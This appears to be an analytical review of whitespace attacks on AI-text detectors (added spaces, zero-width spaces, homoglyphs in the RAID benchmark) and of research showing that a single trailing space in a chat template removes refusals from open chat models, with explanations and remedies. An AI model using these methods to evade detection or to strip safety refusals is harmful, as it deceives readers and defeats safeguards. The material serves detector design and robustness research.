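GPTZero no longer works as Cai and Cui described. In *GPTZero*, a paper by the company's researchers and academic collaborators, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) present a deep-learning classifier that sorts documents into human, AI and mixed. They acknowledge that such a classifier can learn accidental formatting differences between human and AI-written training texts, and they use statistical checks and manual inspection to find and correct these differences. Tian and colleagues found the same type of problem in HC3.

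The current system also removes "extraneous whitespace" when it cleans each document before scoring. This would stop SpaceInfi if it includes correcting the spacing around punctuation, but not if it only collapses repeated spaces. Adam and colleagues do not specify which it does.

To counter deliberate attacks, the researchers add altered texts to the training data. Some come from language models prompted to paraphrase, models built for paraphrasing, and commercial services that promise to make AI-written text look human. Others come from word substitutions that the researchers choose with full access to the classifier. Most of these methods change the wording rather than the spacing, so the cleaning step is probably the main protection against stray spaces.

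The company reports that the classifier caught more than 97% of unaltered texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human ones, across five types of writing that included essays and scientific abstracts. These figures do not show how it would respond to SpaceInfi, but other researchers have since run benchmarks that test a wider range of detectors on text with added spaces.

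GPTZero also objects to tests that treat its detector as a fixed product. It updates the detector regularly and argues that researchers should state exactly which version they tested. Cai and Cui gave the date and said they used a version tailored for ChatGPT, which places their result in mid-2023. Their result does not measure the detector that GPTZero offers in 2026.

HC3 has remained in use longer than the detectors in the experiment. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of several types of detector, takes 23,363 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers from it, including 16,153 from the Reddit source. Researchers who train or test on these answers without removing the spaces risk rewarding a detector for relying on punctuation spacing. Tian and colleagues have published their cleaning function and a cleaned copy of the English answers.

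## Added spaces, paragraph breaks and invisible characters in detector benchmarks

Cai and Cui tested three detectors, and only on AI-written texts. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve detectors on texts by eleven language models, and set each detector to the same false positive rate before attacking it. Three of its eleven attacks add only spaces, blank lines or zero-width spaces. Researchers still use *RAID* to test new detectors.

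### How RAID alters its texts

RAID, short for Robust AI Detection, starts from 14,971 human-written documents of eight kinds: news, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, book summaries and film reviews. Dugan and colleagues gave the titles to eleven language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and collected 509,014 AI-written texts. Each model wrote two or four versions per title, using different rules for choosing the next token. With the copies altered by attacks, the dataset contains 6,287,820 texts, exactly twelve times the number of unaltered ones, so it must also include altered copies of the human documents. The published results for attacked texts cover only the AI-written ones.

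For each detector and each kind of text, the researchers searched for the threshold at which the detector flagged 5% of the human documents, then counted how many AI-written texts it caught. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, could not reach 5% for every kind of text. It flagged 48% of the human Wikipedia articles and 52% of the human recipes, which makes its results look better than they are.

The attacker in this benchmark knows nothing about the detector and gets one attempt. The three attacks work as follows:

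- **Added spaces.** The program picks 20% of the gaps between words at random and adds a space to each. It can pick the same gap twice, which leaves three spaces there. A text of 300 words gains about 60 spaces, whereas SpaceInfi adds one per paragraph.
- **Paragraph breaks.** The program finds the boundaries between sentences and inserts a blank line at half of them.
- **Zero-width spaces.** The program inserts a zero-width space at every opportunity, before and after each visible character.

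Dugan and colleagues set the rates after checking altered texts by hand, aiming to keep the changes inconspicuous. For comparison, their homoglyph attack replaces every letter that has a look-alike in another script, for example swapping the Latin "e" for the Cyrillic one. Their paraphrase attack rewrites the whole text with an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers built to evade detectors.

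### What the twelve detectors caught

Three of the detectors are RoBERTa classifiers, namely HelloSimpleAI and two that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output. RADAR is a larger classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing model. The next four, GLTR, LLMDet, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, use statistics from language models. LLMDet approximates perplexity under ten small models. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the tokens in the text with that of alternatives a model might have chosen. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a baseline calculated from two similar models, which corrects for passages that any model would predict badly. The last four are commercial services, and their results date from around January 2024.

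The table gives the percentage of AI-written texts that each detector caught.

| Detector | Unaltered | Added spaces | Paragraph breaks | Zero-width spaces | Homoglyphs | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa, base | 59.1 | 45.2 | 56.9 | 99.9 | 7.6 | 68.9 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa, large | 56.7 | 40.1 | 55.1 | 99.9 | 21.3 | 72.9 |
| HelloSimpleAI | 44.8 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.2 |
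| RADAR | 70.9 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 82.2 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 97.2 | 24.3 | 47.2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 98.9 | 51.4 | 71.8 |
| LLMDet | 35.0 | 4.4 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 40.6 | 28.5 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 99.1 | 37.7 | 80.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| ZeroGPT | 65.5 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 48.0 | 82.4 | 46.7 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 96.7 |
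| Winston | 71.0 | 46.8 | 69.8 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 52.6 |

On average, the twelve detectors lost 14 percentage points to added spaces, 5 to paragraph breaks, 29 to homoglyphs and only 2 to paraphrasing, in which a large model rewrote every sentence. The effect of added spaces varied widely between detectors. HelloSimpleAI lost 45 points, LLMDet 31, Winston 24, and GLTR and the two OpenAI detectors between 14 and 17 each. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars lost 9 or 10 points, RADAR lost 5, and the other three commercial services hardly changed.

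HelloSimpleAI's collapse fits Cai and Cui's result with a doubled space, though under RAID's version of the attack it detected almost none of the altered AI text. Its threshold for scientific abstracts was only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must have scored nearly all the altered abstracts as almost certainly human. It was also the only detector that paragraph breaks seriously harmed. Without HelloSimpleAI, the average loss from paragraph breaks would be 2 points.

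The two OpenAI detectors use the same RoBERTa tokeniser as HelloSimpleAI, so a doubled space gives them the same unusual tokens, but they lost about a third as much. This supports the view that HelloSimpleAI failed because of the formatting of its training data, HC3. However, OpenAI trained its detectors on a different model's output and different human texts, which could also explain the gap.

For detectors that use perplexity, 60 extra spaces should matter far more than one. A text of 300 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a perplexity of 2. If the tokeniser turns the extra spaces into 60 more tokens, each with a probability of one in a hundred, perplexity rises to about 3.8. In RAID, the largest version of GPT-2 gave ChatGPT's texts an average perplexity of 9.3 and human texts 21.2, so nearly doubling the first figure would close most of the gap. The real effect is probably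 smaller, because after several doubled spaces in a text, a language model will usually give the next one a higher probability.

### Zero-width spaces push verdicts to one extreme

Dugan and colleagues noticed that zero-width spaces seemed to make detectors label either everything or nothing as AI-written, and left the cause to future research. Five detectors caught more than 97% of the altered texts, many more than without the attack, while HelloSimpleAI caught none and Originality caught 4.9%.

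Repetition probably explains part of this. A zero-width space after every letter breaks each word into single characters and puts the same invisible token, or group of tokens, between them. A language model can predict that token almost perfectly once the pattern is established. If each letter has a probability of 0.3 and each zero-width space 0.99, perplexity is about 1.8, far below that of normal prose. GLTR measures how many tokens rank among a model's most likely predictions, and at least half the tokens in such a text would rank there.

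A trained classifier has no such rule, so its classification of a sequence unlike anything in its training data depends on what it happened to learn. OpenAI's two detectors classified almost all these texts as AI-written, while HelloSimpleAI classified them all as human, although all three use the same tokeniser.

A detector may have a high catch rate under this attack without recognising AI writing. If the same explanation holds, a detector would also flag a human essay with a zero-width space after every letter, and someone could use the attack to discredit a human author. The altered human documents in RAID would show whether this happens, but Dugan and colleagues give no false positive rates for them.

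### Shuffling the text

In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) propose a detector that measures the change in a text's perplexity after scrambling. They reason that each step in a language model's text follows smoothly from the last, so scrambling should raise its perplexity more than that of human writing.

The program goes through a text one paragraph at a time and shuffles the sentences, or the words if the paragraph has only one sentence. It then uses GPT-Neo, a fairly small open model, to compute the perplexity of the original and shuffled versions. From these two numbers it calculates their sum, difference and ratio, and two other measures of relative change. It checks whether each value is more typical of AI-written or human texts of that kind, and classifies the text by majority vote. La Cava and Tagarelli worked out the typical values from RAID's human documents and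 their GPT-3 counterparts.

They compared the method with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on the RAID benchmark. The figures below are the percentage of AI-written texts each detector missed.

| Attack | Luminol-AIDetect | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 12.1 | 8.7 | 21.5 |
| Paragraph breaks | 6.8 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Zero-width spaces | 0.2 | 40.8 | 96.6 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.6 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
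| Paraphrase | 18.7 | 13.8 | 17.1 |

Luminol-AIDetect's shuffling helped greatly against zero-width spaces and homoglyphs, but Binoculars did better against ordinary spaces and blank lines. La Cava and Tagarelli report almost no false positives for Luminol-AIDetect, their own method, compared with about 1% for Binoculars and 2% for Fast-DetectGPT. However, they list one group of settings that minimises false positives and another that minimises misses, so a single version may not achieve both.

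La Cava and Tagarelli attribute the robustness to shuffling, which they say mitigates noise at the level of characters. Zero-width spaces move with the words that contain them, so the original and the shuffled version contain the same number. If the characters multiply both perplexities by the same factor, their ratio stays the same. This explanation is reasonable, but it would leave the detector about as accurate as before, and the detector missed fewer texts under the attack (0.2%) than without it (3.1%). A zero-width space after each full stop may instead prevent the program from finding where sentences end. The program would then treat a long paragraph as one sentence and shuffle its words, which raises perplexity much more. The same would happen to human texts, but La Cava and Tagarelli altered only AI-written ones.

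#### Two studies that disagree

Dugan and colleagues found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed about 1% of texts with zero-width spaces. La Cava and Tagarelli, using texts from the same benchmark, found that they missed 41% and 97%. Dugan and colleagues allowed 5% false positives, while La Cava and Tagarelli allowed 1% or 2%, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The studies also disagree about unaltered texts, of which Binoculars missed 20% in the first study and under 2% in the second. La Cava and Tagarelli's totals suggest that they used one text per model and title instead of two or four, and they may have left out the versions that are hardest to detect.

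Neither difference explains why the verdict on zero-width spaces reversed. One possible reason is that both detectors compare how unpredictable a text is with how unpredictable a model would expect it to be at the same points. When most tokens are nearly certain, both values are close to zero, and a small change in the models or the code can shift the result in either direction. Until someone runs both set-ups on the same texts, neither set of figures is a safe guide to how the detectors would perform elsewhere.

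#### Paragraphs as a giveaway

La Cava and Tagarelli's statistics suggest a layout problem in RAID. The human documents average 1.00 paragraphs in every category, including news articles of about 19 sentences. Published news stories normally have many paragraphs, so the breaks probably disappeared when the source datasets were compiled. The AI-written texts kept their breaks, averaging from 2.4 paragraphs in abstracts to 18.6 in poems.

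Paragraph breaks affect Luminol-AIDetect because they determine how it shuffles text. GPT-3's news articles averaged 1.13 sentences per paragraph, so the program mostly shuffled the words within sentences, which turns them into nonsense. In the human articles, it only moved whole sentences. The ratio of shuffled to original perplexity was on average 39.3 higher for GPT-3's news than for human news.

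Scientific abstracts are the best check on the effect of paragraph breaks, because GPT-3's abstracts averaged 1.08 paragraphs, almost the same as the human ones. The difference in the ratio shrank to 0.11 and was not significant in one of the two statistical tests, though a modest difference appeared when the researchers used GPT-2 to measure perplexity. Much of the signal in the other categories may therefore come from blank lines. If so, the detector could perform much worse on human writing with normal paragraphs, and an attacker could weaken it by deleting paragraph breaks, which RAID's attacks never do.

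The same layout may also make paragraph insertion look like a weaker attack than it is. In RAID, extra blank lines make an AI-written text less like the human ones, so any detector that has learned this difference from the dataset will catch the text more easily.

### Training on attacked texts

In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on RAID itself. A small language model assigns a probability to each token, and the detector treats the sequence of probabilities as a signal. A wavelet transform slides a short wave of adjustable width along the signal and records how well the two match, which measures how strongly the signal fluctuates at each point over short and long stretches of text. An image classifier then labels the resulting two-dimensional map as human or AI. Liu and colleagues expected human writing to produce irregular spikes and AI-written text to produce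 smoother, more regular patterns.

An odd space would be a problem for this method because an improbable token also changes the signal abruptly. The researchers therefore trained one version on about 6 million RAID texts, including attacked ones, and another without the attacked texts or those written with more varied rules for choosing tokens. They tested both versions on texts from 100 titles held out of training, with and without the eleven attacks.

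AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The wavelet method scored 0.979 with the full training data and 0.836 with less, while Binoculars scored 0.841 without any training on RAID. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they caught 54.7%, 7.8% and 35.8% of AI-written texts, respectively. Without the full training data, the wavelet method therefore had no advantage over Binoculars. These scores combine all the attacks, so the results for added spaces and zero-width spaces alone may be higher or lower.

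The extra training also lowered scores on texts from successive versions of four newer model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The fully trained detector scored 0.739 to 0.818, below both the version trained on less data (0.784 to 0.877) and Binoculars (0.801 to 0.841) on all four families. Evidently, some of what the fully trained detector learned from RAID applied only to RAID. This could include the layout of the human documents, because line breaks are tokens and so are part of the signal too.

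### Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

RAID is entirely in English. *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a comparable benchmark of about 84,000 texts in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. It contains human academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews, along with counterparts that GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote from keywords in the originals.

Two of their seven attacks resemble RAID's but alter the text more. The whitespace attack inserts and deletes spaces at a rate of about 20%, and the deletions join words that RAID's attack would leave separate. The paragraph attack adds paragraphs of neutral text from the same field, so it changes the wording as well as the layout.

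Devalla and colleagues found that trained classifiers did well on texts similar to their training data. Methods that need no training, such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did considerably worse under attack and on models new to the test. The attacks reduced overall performance most in Hindi. These findings combine all seven attacks, including paraphrases and misspellings, so added spaces may have contributed little to the decline in Hindi.

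Each result should also be compared with the same detector's performance on unaltered text in that language, because an attack can do little further damage to a detector that already misses most AI-written text. La Cava and Tagarelli tested 18 languages, not including these three, without any attack. Binoculars missed 0.3% of AI-written news articles in English but 82% on average across the 18.

### Normalising text before detection

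RAID offers indirect evidence that normalisation works as a defence for detectors. GPTZero detected 66.2% of texts under each of four attacks (added spaces, paragraph breaks, zero-width spaces and homoglyphs), 0.3 points below its rate without an attack. These attacks change the tokens in very different ways, so the identical results suggest that GPTZero converted the altered texts back to nearly the same input before scoring them. Originality withstood added spaces but failed against zero-width spaces and homoglyphs, as one would expect if it collapsed repeated spaces and left other characters unchanged. Both companies may have changed their systems since January 2024.

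In a more direct test, which used look-alike letters (homoglyphs) instead of spaces, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, replaced 20% of the characters in AI-written English texts, and 41% of the texts then evaded a RoBERTa detector. Applying NFKC, a standard Unicode normalisation that merges variant forms of the same character, left the evasion rate at 41%, because a Cyrillic letter is a different character from the Latin letter it resembles. Using a table to map the look-alikes to Latin letters cut the rate to 2%.

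NFKC would also do little against RAID's spaces. It turns non-breaking spaces and most fixed-width spaces into ordinary ones, but does not collapse repeated spaces or remove zero-width ones. A developer has to choose rules that match the attack, as Creanga and Dinu did with their table.

Their result also shows the limits of cleaning. Mapping letters repairs the damage from the attack, but it only returns the detector to its original performance, which was poor. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 76.3% of human scientific abstracts as AI-written.

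#### A worked example

An attacker alters the sentence "The tide came in, and the boat rose" by adding a space after "tide", another before the comma, and three zero-width spaces. In the table, "·" stands for an ordinary space and "¦" for a zero-width space.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Altered text | The·tide·¦·came·in·¦,·and·the·b¦oat·rose. |
| 1. Strip zero-width spaces | The·tide··came·in·,·and·the·boat·rose. |
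| 2. Collapse repeated spaces | The·tide·came·in·,·and·the·boat·rose. |
| 3. Remove spaces before punctuation | The·tide·came·in,·and·the·boat·rose. |

The program has to strip zero-width spaces before it cleans up ordinary ones. If it collapsed repeated spaces first, it would miss the two after "tide" because a zero-width space separates them. It would also find no space directly before the comma. Stripping the zero-width spaces at the end would then leave "tide··came·in·,", and the detector would receive both the double space and the space before the comma.

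Step 1 completely undoes RAID's zero-width attack, but it also removes legitimate line-break marks from Thai and Khmer text. Many cleaning programs also delete the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, which control how letters combine in Hindi and Persian. The joiner also holds some emoji together. A rule designed for English could therefore corrupt the texts in a benchmark such as *IndicDetect*.

Step 2 undoes RAID's added spaces. It also removes the indentation of Python code and poetry, the alignment of columns in plain-text tables, and the double space that some typists put after a full stop. The rule in the example leaves line breaks alone. A stricter version that turned them into spaces would undo paragraph insertion, but it would also remove the breaks between real paragraphs, list items and lines of verse. Luminol-AIDetect would then lack the paragraphs it needs for shuffling.

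Step 3 undoes SpaceInfi, but it also removes the space before a question mark in French, turns "well done :)" into "well done:)", and joins filenames such as ".profile" to the word before them.

None of the steps would repair a split word such as "bo at". Deleting all whitespace would repair it and also rejoin a word written vertically, but most detectors rely on word boundaries and would need retraining.

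#### Cleaning the training data too

The loss of layout is a lesser problem, since a detector can score a cleaned copy and leave the user's document untouched. A greater risk is that the detector was trained on uncleaned texts, as HelloSimpleAI was, with stray spaces in its human training texts. Removing such spaces from incoming text would stop SpaceInfi, but it would also remove a feature the classifier uses to identify human writing, and might lead it to flag more human authors. The developer would need to clean the training data in the same way, retrain the classifier and choose a new threshold on cleaned human texts.

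Cleaning a text also removes evidence that someone altered it. Hardly anyone types a zero-width space after every letter by accident, so a program could count these characters before deleting them and report the count separately from the detector's score. A teacher would then know that someone had altered the file, regardless of who wrote the words. Doubled spaces and spaced commas would be much weaker evidence, because people often produce them by accident.

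## A trailing space that weakened a chat model's refusals

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report that Vicuna-7B, an open model, stopped refusing harmful requests altogether when one space was added to the text that software wraps around the user's message. Without the space, it had refused 97 of 100. They discovered this through an error in another experiment. Someone typing in an ordinary chat window could not have added the space, because users don't control that surrounding text.

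### The chat template

A chat model continues a single text, so a program first puts the user's message into a fixed form called the chat template. Vicuna's template consists of a description of a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant, the label "USER:", the message, and the label "ASSISTANT:". Whatever the model predicts after that last colon is its answer. Developers use the same template when they train the model to refuse harmful requests.

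Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, write the input for a single turn as

$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

where ⊕ joins sequences of tokens, *b* and *e* mark the beginning and end of a turn, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the labels for the user and the assistant, and *m* is the user's message. Lin and colleagues sent the model *x* ⊕ *s* instead, with a single space as *s*. The space therefore occupies the place where the answer should begin.

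The effect depended on where the space was. On Vicuna-7B, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 3% when the space was at the start of the template, before the user's message or after it. Doubling the spaces between the parts of the template also had no effect.

### Results on 100 requests

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests that other researchers wrote to test refusals. Lin and colleagues tried 100 of them, with and without the space, on eight families of open models. The models always chose the most probable next token, so chance played no part in the answers. The version published in 2025 added the last three models in the table. The final column, calculated from the other two, gives the net loss as a share of the original refusals.

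| Model | Harmful answers without the space | With the space | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% | 47% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% | 41% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% | 72% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% | 92% |
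| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% | 92% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% | 73% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% | 37% |

Falcon already answered 73 of the requests without the space, so its 84% isn't evidence of a larger effect than Mistral's 58%. MPT answered only six more requests with the space, which is weak evidence of any effect. The effect is clear for Vicuna and Guanaco, and the larger versions of both also answered most of the requests they had refused without the space.

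### Counting refusals

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as harmful unless it contained a refusal phrase from a set list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The two lead authors then read 80 answers, ten from each model, and agreed with the automatic label on 74. The exceptions they describe include gibberish, refusals in other languages and harmless replies.

Six errors in 80 cannot explain a jump from 3% to 100%. But ten answers per model are too few to show whether the errors are concentrated in one model, which could matter for the smaller changes. The label "harmful" also fits some of the printed examples only loosely. When asked for a message spreading fake news, Vicuna wrote that the moon had landed on the White House. ChatGLM's response to a request about identity theft included a numbered item describing it as a serious crime and recommending precautions. Such an answer counts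 as a successful attack unless it contains one of the listed phrases.

The list can also cause a harmful answer to be counted as a refusal. It includes "Sorry" and "As an", either of which could appear in a fraudulent email written by the model. Jiang and colleagues used phrase matching too, but added a second score from a moderation model that judged the content of each answer.

### From a lone space to a numbered list

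Lin and colleagues begin their explanation with the tokeniser. Xu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) that most tokenisers, including GPT-2's, attach a space to the word that follows. " Sorry" can therefore be a single token, and a space gets its own token only where the tokeniser has not merged it with what follows.

To find out where this happens, Lin and colleagues tokenised 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text, and recorded what followed each lone space. For five of the six tokenisers, a number followed in 96% to 100% of cases. For Falcon's, a number followed in 53% of cases and punctuation in 34%. The figure for numbers was 96% with Llama-2's tokeniser, which Vicuna, Guanaco and the first Llama also use.

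A model trained on text like this would learn to expect a number after a lone space. If it begins its answer with "1", it will probably continue with a numbered list, a common form for helpful answers. Lin and colleagues searched 365,184 answers from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found lists in 27%. Refusals had already been removed from that collection, so the figure cannot show whether lists are rarer among refusals, though they presumably are.

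Finally, an answer tends to continue as it began, because the model predicts each token from those before it. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites supporting measurements, in which models with and without safety training differed mainly in the first few tokens of their answers. If the first token is a number rather than "I" or "Sorry", much of the refusal training may never take effect.

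### How well the explanation fits

Lin and colleagues first checked whether the space changed the models' predictions. They took the *k* most probable next tokens with and without the space, for *k* = 5, 10, 30 and 100, and measured how many appeared in both sets. The overlap was low for the affected models and nearly complete for Llama-2 and Llama-3 at *k* = 100. It was especially low for Vicuna and MPT, which the researchers describe as among the models with the highest rates of harmful answers. Their own results contradict this for MPT, which lost only 7% of its refusals, so a large change in the predictions is evidently not enough to make a model comply.

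The published version also reports what kind of token each model produced first. The table gives the most common kind, with its share of the 100 answers.

| Model | First token without the space | First token with the space | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Letters, 100% | Number, 82% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | Letters, 100% | Number, 98% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Space, 100% | Number, 97% | 47% |
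| ChatGLM-6B | Letters, 72% | Letters, 82% | 59% |
| Falcon-7B | Space, 86% | Punctuation, 100% | 41% |
| Llama-7B | Space, 100% | Space, 100% | 92% |
| MPT-7B | Other, 100% | Space, 100% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Space, 100% | Letters, 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Other, 100% | Other, 100% | 3% |

No model began its responses with a number before the researchers added the space. Afterwards, Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral usually did, which is good evidence for the explanation in those three cases. The preprint had claimed the same shift for every model except Llama-2 and Llama-3, but the table does not support this. ChatGLM lost 59% of its refusals while still beginning its responses with letters. The first Llama might have produced a number second, after the space, but the figures cover only the first token.

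An answer that begins with a number does not always comply with the request. Mistral began 97 answers with a number, but only 58 of its answers counted as harmful, so at least 39 began with a number and still contained a refusal phrase. All of Vicuna's answers counted as harmful, including the 18 that did not begin with a number.

Other characters complicate the picture further. These are the rates of harmful answers when Lin and colleagues put different characters at the end of the template:

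| Added character | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Mistral-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 36% | 21% | 73% |
| Space | 100% | 100% | 58% | 87% |
| Two spaces | 21% | 53% | 49% | 89% |
| Tab | 6% | 55% | 37% | 96% |
| Line break | 26% | 75% | 53% | 96% |
| Hashtag | 87% | 69% | 71% | 97% |

(Falcon's figure for the space is 84% in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.)

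Two spaces did far less damage to Vicuna than one, which suggests that not every departure from the familiar template is enough. The tokeniser may have a separate token for a double space, which would appear in different contexts from a single one and would help explain the difference. The explanation based on numbers fits the hashtag less well. Lin and colleagues also searched Vicuna's vocabulary and found many single characters, mostly from non-Latin scripts, that raised the attack's success rate to 99% or 100%. When the tokenisers of ChatGLM, Llama-2 and Mistral split web text, letters usually followed the characters that the search had found, not numbers. Some of the responses counted as successes are probably gibberish, which the researchers saw more often with characters other than the space.

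Work by Xu and colleagues suggests another reason the lone space is so effective. They study prompts that end partway through a token. Given a text ending in "natural language processin", Llama-3.2-1B assigned the final "g" a probability of only 0.002. In its training data "processing" was always a single token, so the separate pieces "process" and "in" are evidence that the next letter is not "g". Likewise, if a refusal normally begins with " I" or " Sorry" as one token, a space standing alone would be evidence that neither word comes next, and would suppress the usual refusal whether or not it also led to a number. Xu and colleagues did not test refusals, so this is a conjecture, but it would cover models such as ChatGLM, which the list explanation does not.

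#### A proof about the last token

Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the importance of the final position. Attention is the operation by which a model weighs the tokens in its input. If the added token has the vector *s*, the weight it gives to position *j* is

$$A_j = \frac{\exp(s^\top H x_j)}{\sum_{r=1}^{T+1} \exp(s^\top H x_r)}$$

where *T* is the original number of tokens, *x*ᵣ is the vector at position *r*, *x*ₜ₊₁ is *s* itself, with *t* = *T*, and *H* is a matrix learned in training. Suppose that a few tokens in the request are what would normally lead the model to refuse. The researchers prove that some *s* reduces the weight on all of them to as little as one likes. They choose *s* so that *s*ᵀ*Hq* = 0 for each critical token *q*, which makes the numerator exp(0) = 1. They then lengthen *s*, so that the term exp(*s*ᵀ*Hs*) in the denominator grows without limit.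 In effect, the last token attends almost entirely to itself.

The proof assumes that there are fewer critical tokens than dimensions and that a matrix *H* is positive definite. The second assumption need not hold for attention in real models. The proof also shows only that a suitable vector exists. A tokeniser has a fixed set of tokens, and the researchers do not show that the space token has such a vector.

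### Why Llama-2 and Llama-3 resisted

Llama-2 uses the same tokeniser as Vicuna and Guanaco, so tokenisation alone cannot account for its resistance. The table of first tokens contains a clue. Llama-2 normally began every answer with a lone space, but when the template already supplied one, it went straight to a word. Lin and colleagues concluded that something in its fine-tuning had taught it to do this. The template's extra space therefore replaces the one Llama-2 would have produced itself, and the model can refuse as usual.

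They tested the idea by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna-7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully chosen answers. They trained one copy on the unaltered examples and the other on examples with a space token in front. When they then added the space to the template, the first copy gave harmful answers to 99% of requests and the second to 23%. Fine-tuning seems to reduce the effect of a lone space, but 23% is well above the original Vicuna's base rate of 3%, and the second copy remained vulnerable to punctuation marks.

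An opening space cannot fully explain Llama-2's resistance, because Mistral and the first Llama also began every answer with one and still lost 47% and 92% of their refusals, respectively. Llama-2 may have had more thorough refusal training. Llama-3 needs a different explanation, because its answers did not begin with a space.

It is also unclear which version of Llama-3 the researchers tested. Their list of models links to the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has not had chat training. The tested model refused all 100 requests, which a base model would be unlikely to do, so the link may be a mistake. The list also links to a base version of the first Llama, whose 99 refusals are just as puzzling.

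The resistance did not extend to longer insertions. Jiang and colleagues placed the opening words of a compliant answer after the assistant's label. The chat version of Llama-3-8B refused no requests in the strongest variant of this attack, by their phrase-matching score.

### Who could add the space

Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the template but not the model's weights. The attacker might intercept the text on its way to the model or alter a template in a shared software library. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes another way to change the template, through GGUF, a file format for distributing open models. A GGUF file stores the template as text alongside the weights, and the software that runs the model loads the template automatically. Anyone who passes on the file can change the template with ordinary editing tools.

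An attacker with this much control has better options than a space, such as the longer insertions that Jiang and colleagues used. Lin and colleagues describe their work as a way of probing models rather than a practical attack, although they call the attack "feasible" in the preprint's ethics section. An accident is more plausible, and they warn that an engineer could easily leave an extra space at the end of a long template without noticing. Ordinary performance tests might not reveal the mistake either. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the space lowered Mistral-7B's score only from 38.7% to 36.3% under strict marking.

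A related mistake is using the wrong template altogether, which might happen when an engineer replaces one model with another and keeps the old template. When Lin and colleagues imitated this, every model except Mistral gave more harmful answers than with its own template.

### Remedies

The easiest protection is to compare the completed template with the one used in training, character by character, before the model runs. Deleting trailing whitespace would be less reliable because some templates correctly end with a line break. The comparison requires developers to publish the exact template, but Lin and colleagues found that documentation was often poor. Only five of the eight original families supplied a template configuration with the model files.

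A second approach changes how the model continues a prompt that ends awkwardly. "Token healing" removes the last token or tokens and restricts the model to continuations that begin with the removed text. If the template ended in a lone space, the model could then choose " I" or " Sorry" as a single token. Xu and colleagues found that token healing gave mixed results on prompts that ended partway through a token. An exact method, which considers every token sequence that could cover the end of the prompt, restored accuracy to 100% on their test of repeating a sentence. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a method of this kind that leaves the model's probabilities essentially unchanged. Developers can also split some tokens at random during training so that the model learns what its tokens contain, an option listed in *SuperBPE* (2025). None of these works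 reports a test on refusals.

Safety training can also cover altered templates directly. Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial training protected a model against changes to its template but considerably reduced its general performance. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) instead trains a model to respond consistently with and without the template. The paper gives selected examples, which don't show how often this works. In them, a safety-trained reasoning model called STAR-1 refuses harmful requests inside the template but complies without it, while the model trained for consistency refuses in both cases.

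*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Training with the chat template made the resulting model less safe. Mixing in examples without the template limited this effect, but no mixture was safer than leaving the template out entirely.

### Newer models

In the published version, Lin and colleagues also tested two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through interfaces that let a developer supply the start of an answer. With the space added, Claude's rate of harmful answers stayed at 0% and GPT-3.5's fell from 19% to 15%. Adding "1" raised the rates to 28% and 58%. The abstract states that both models "demonstrate the same behavior", which is true of several other characters but not of the space. The result for "1" does support the idea that a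 list can displace a refusal, since the researchers supplied the number themselves.

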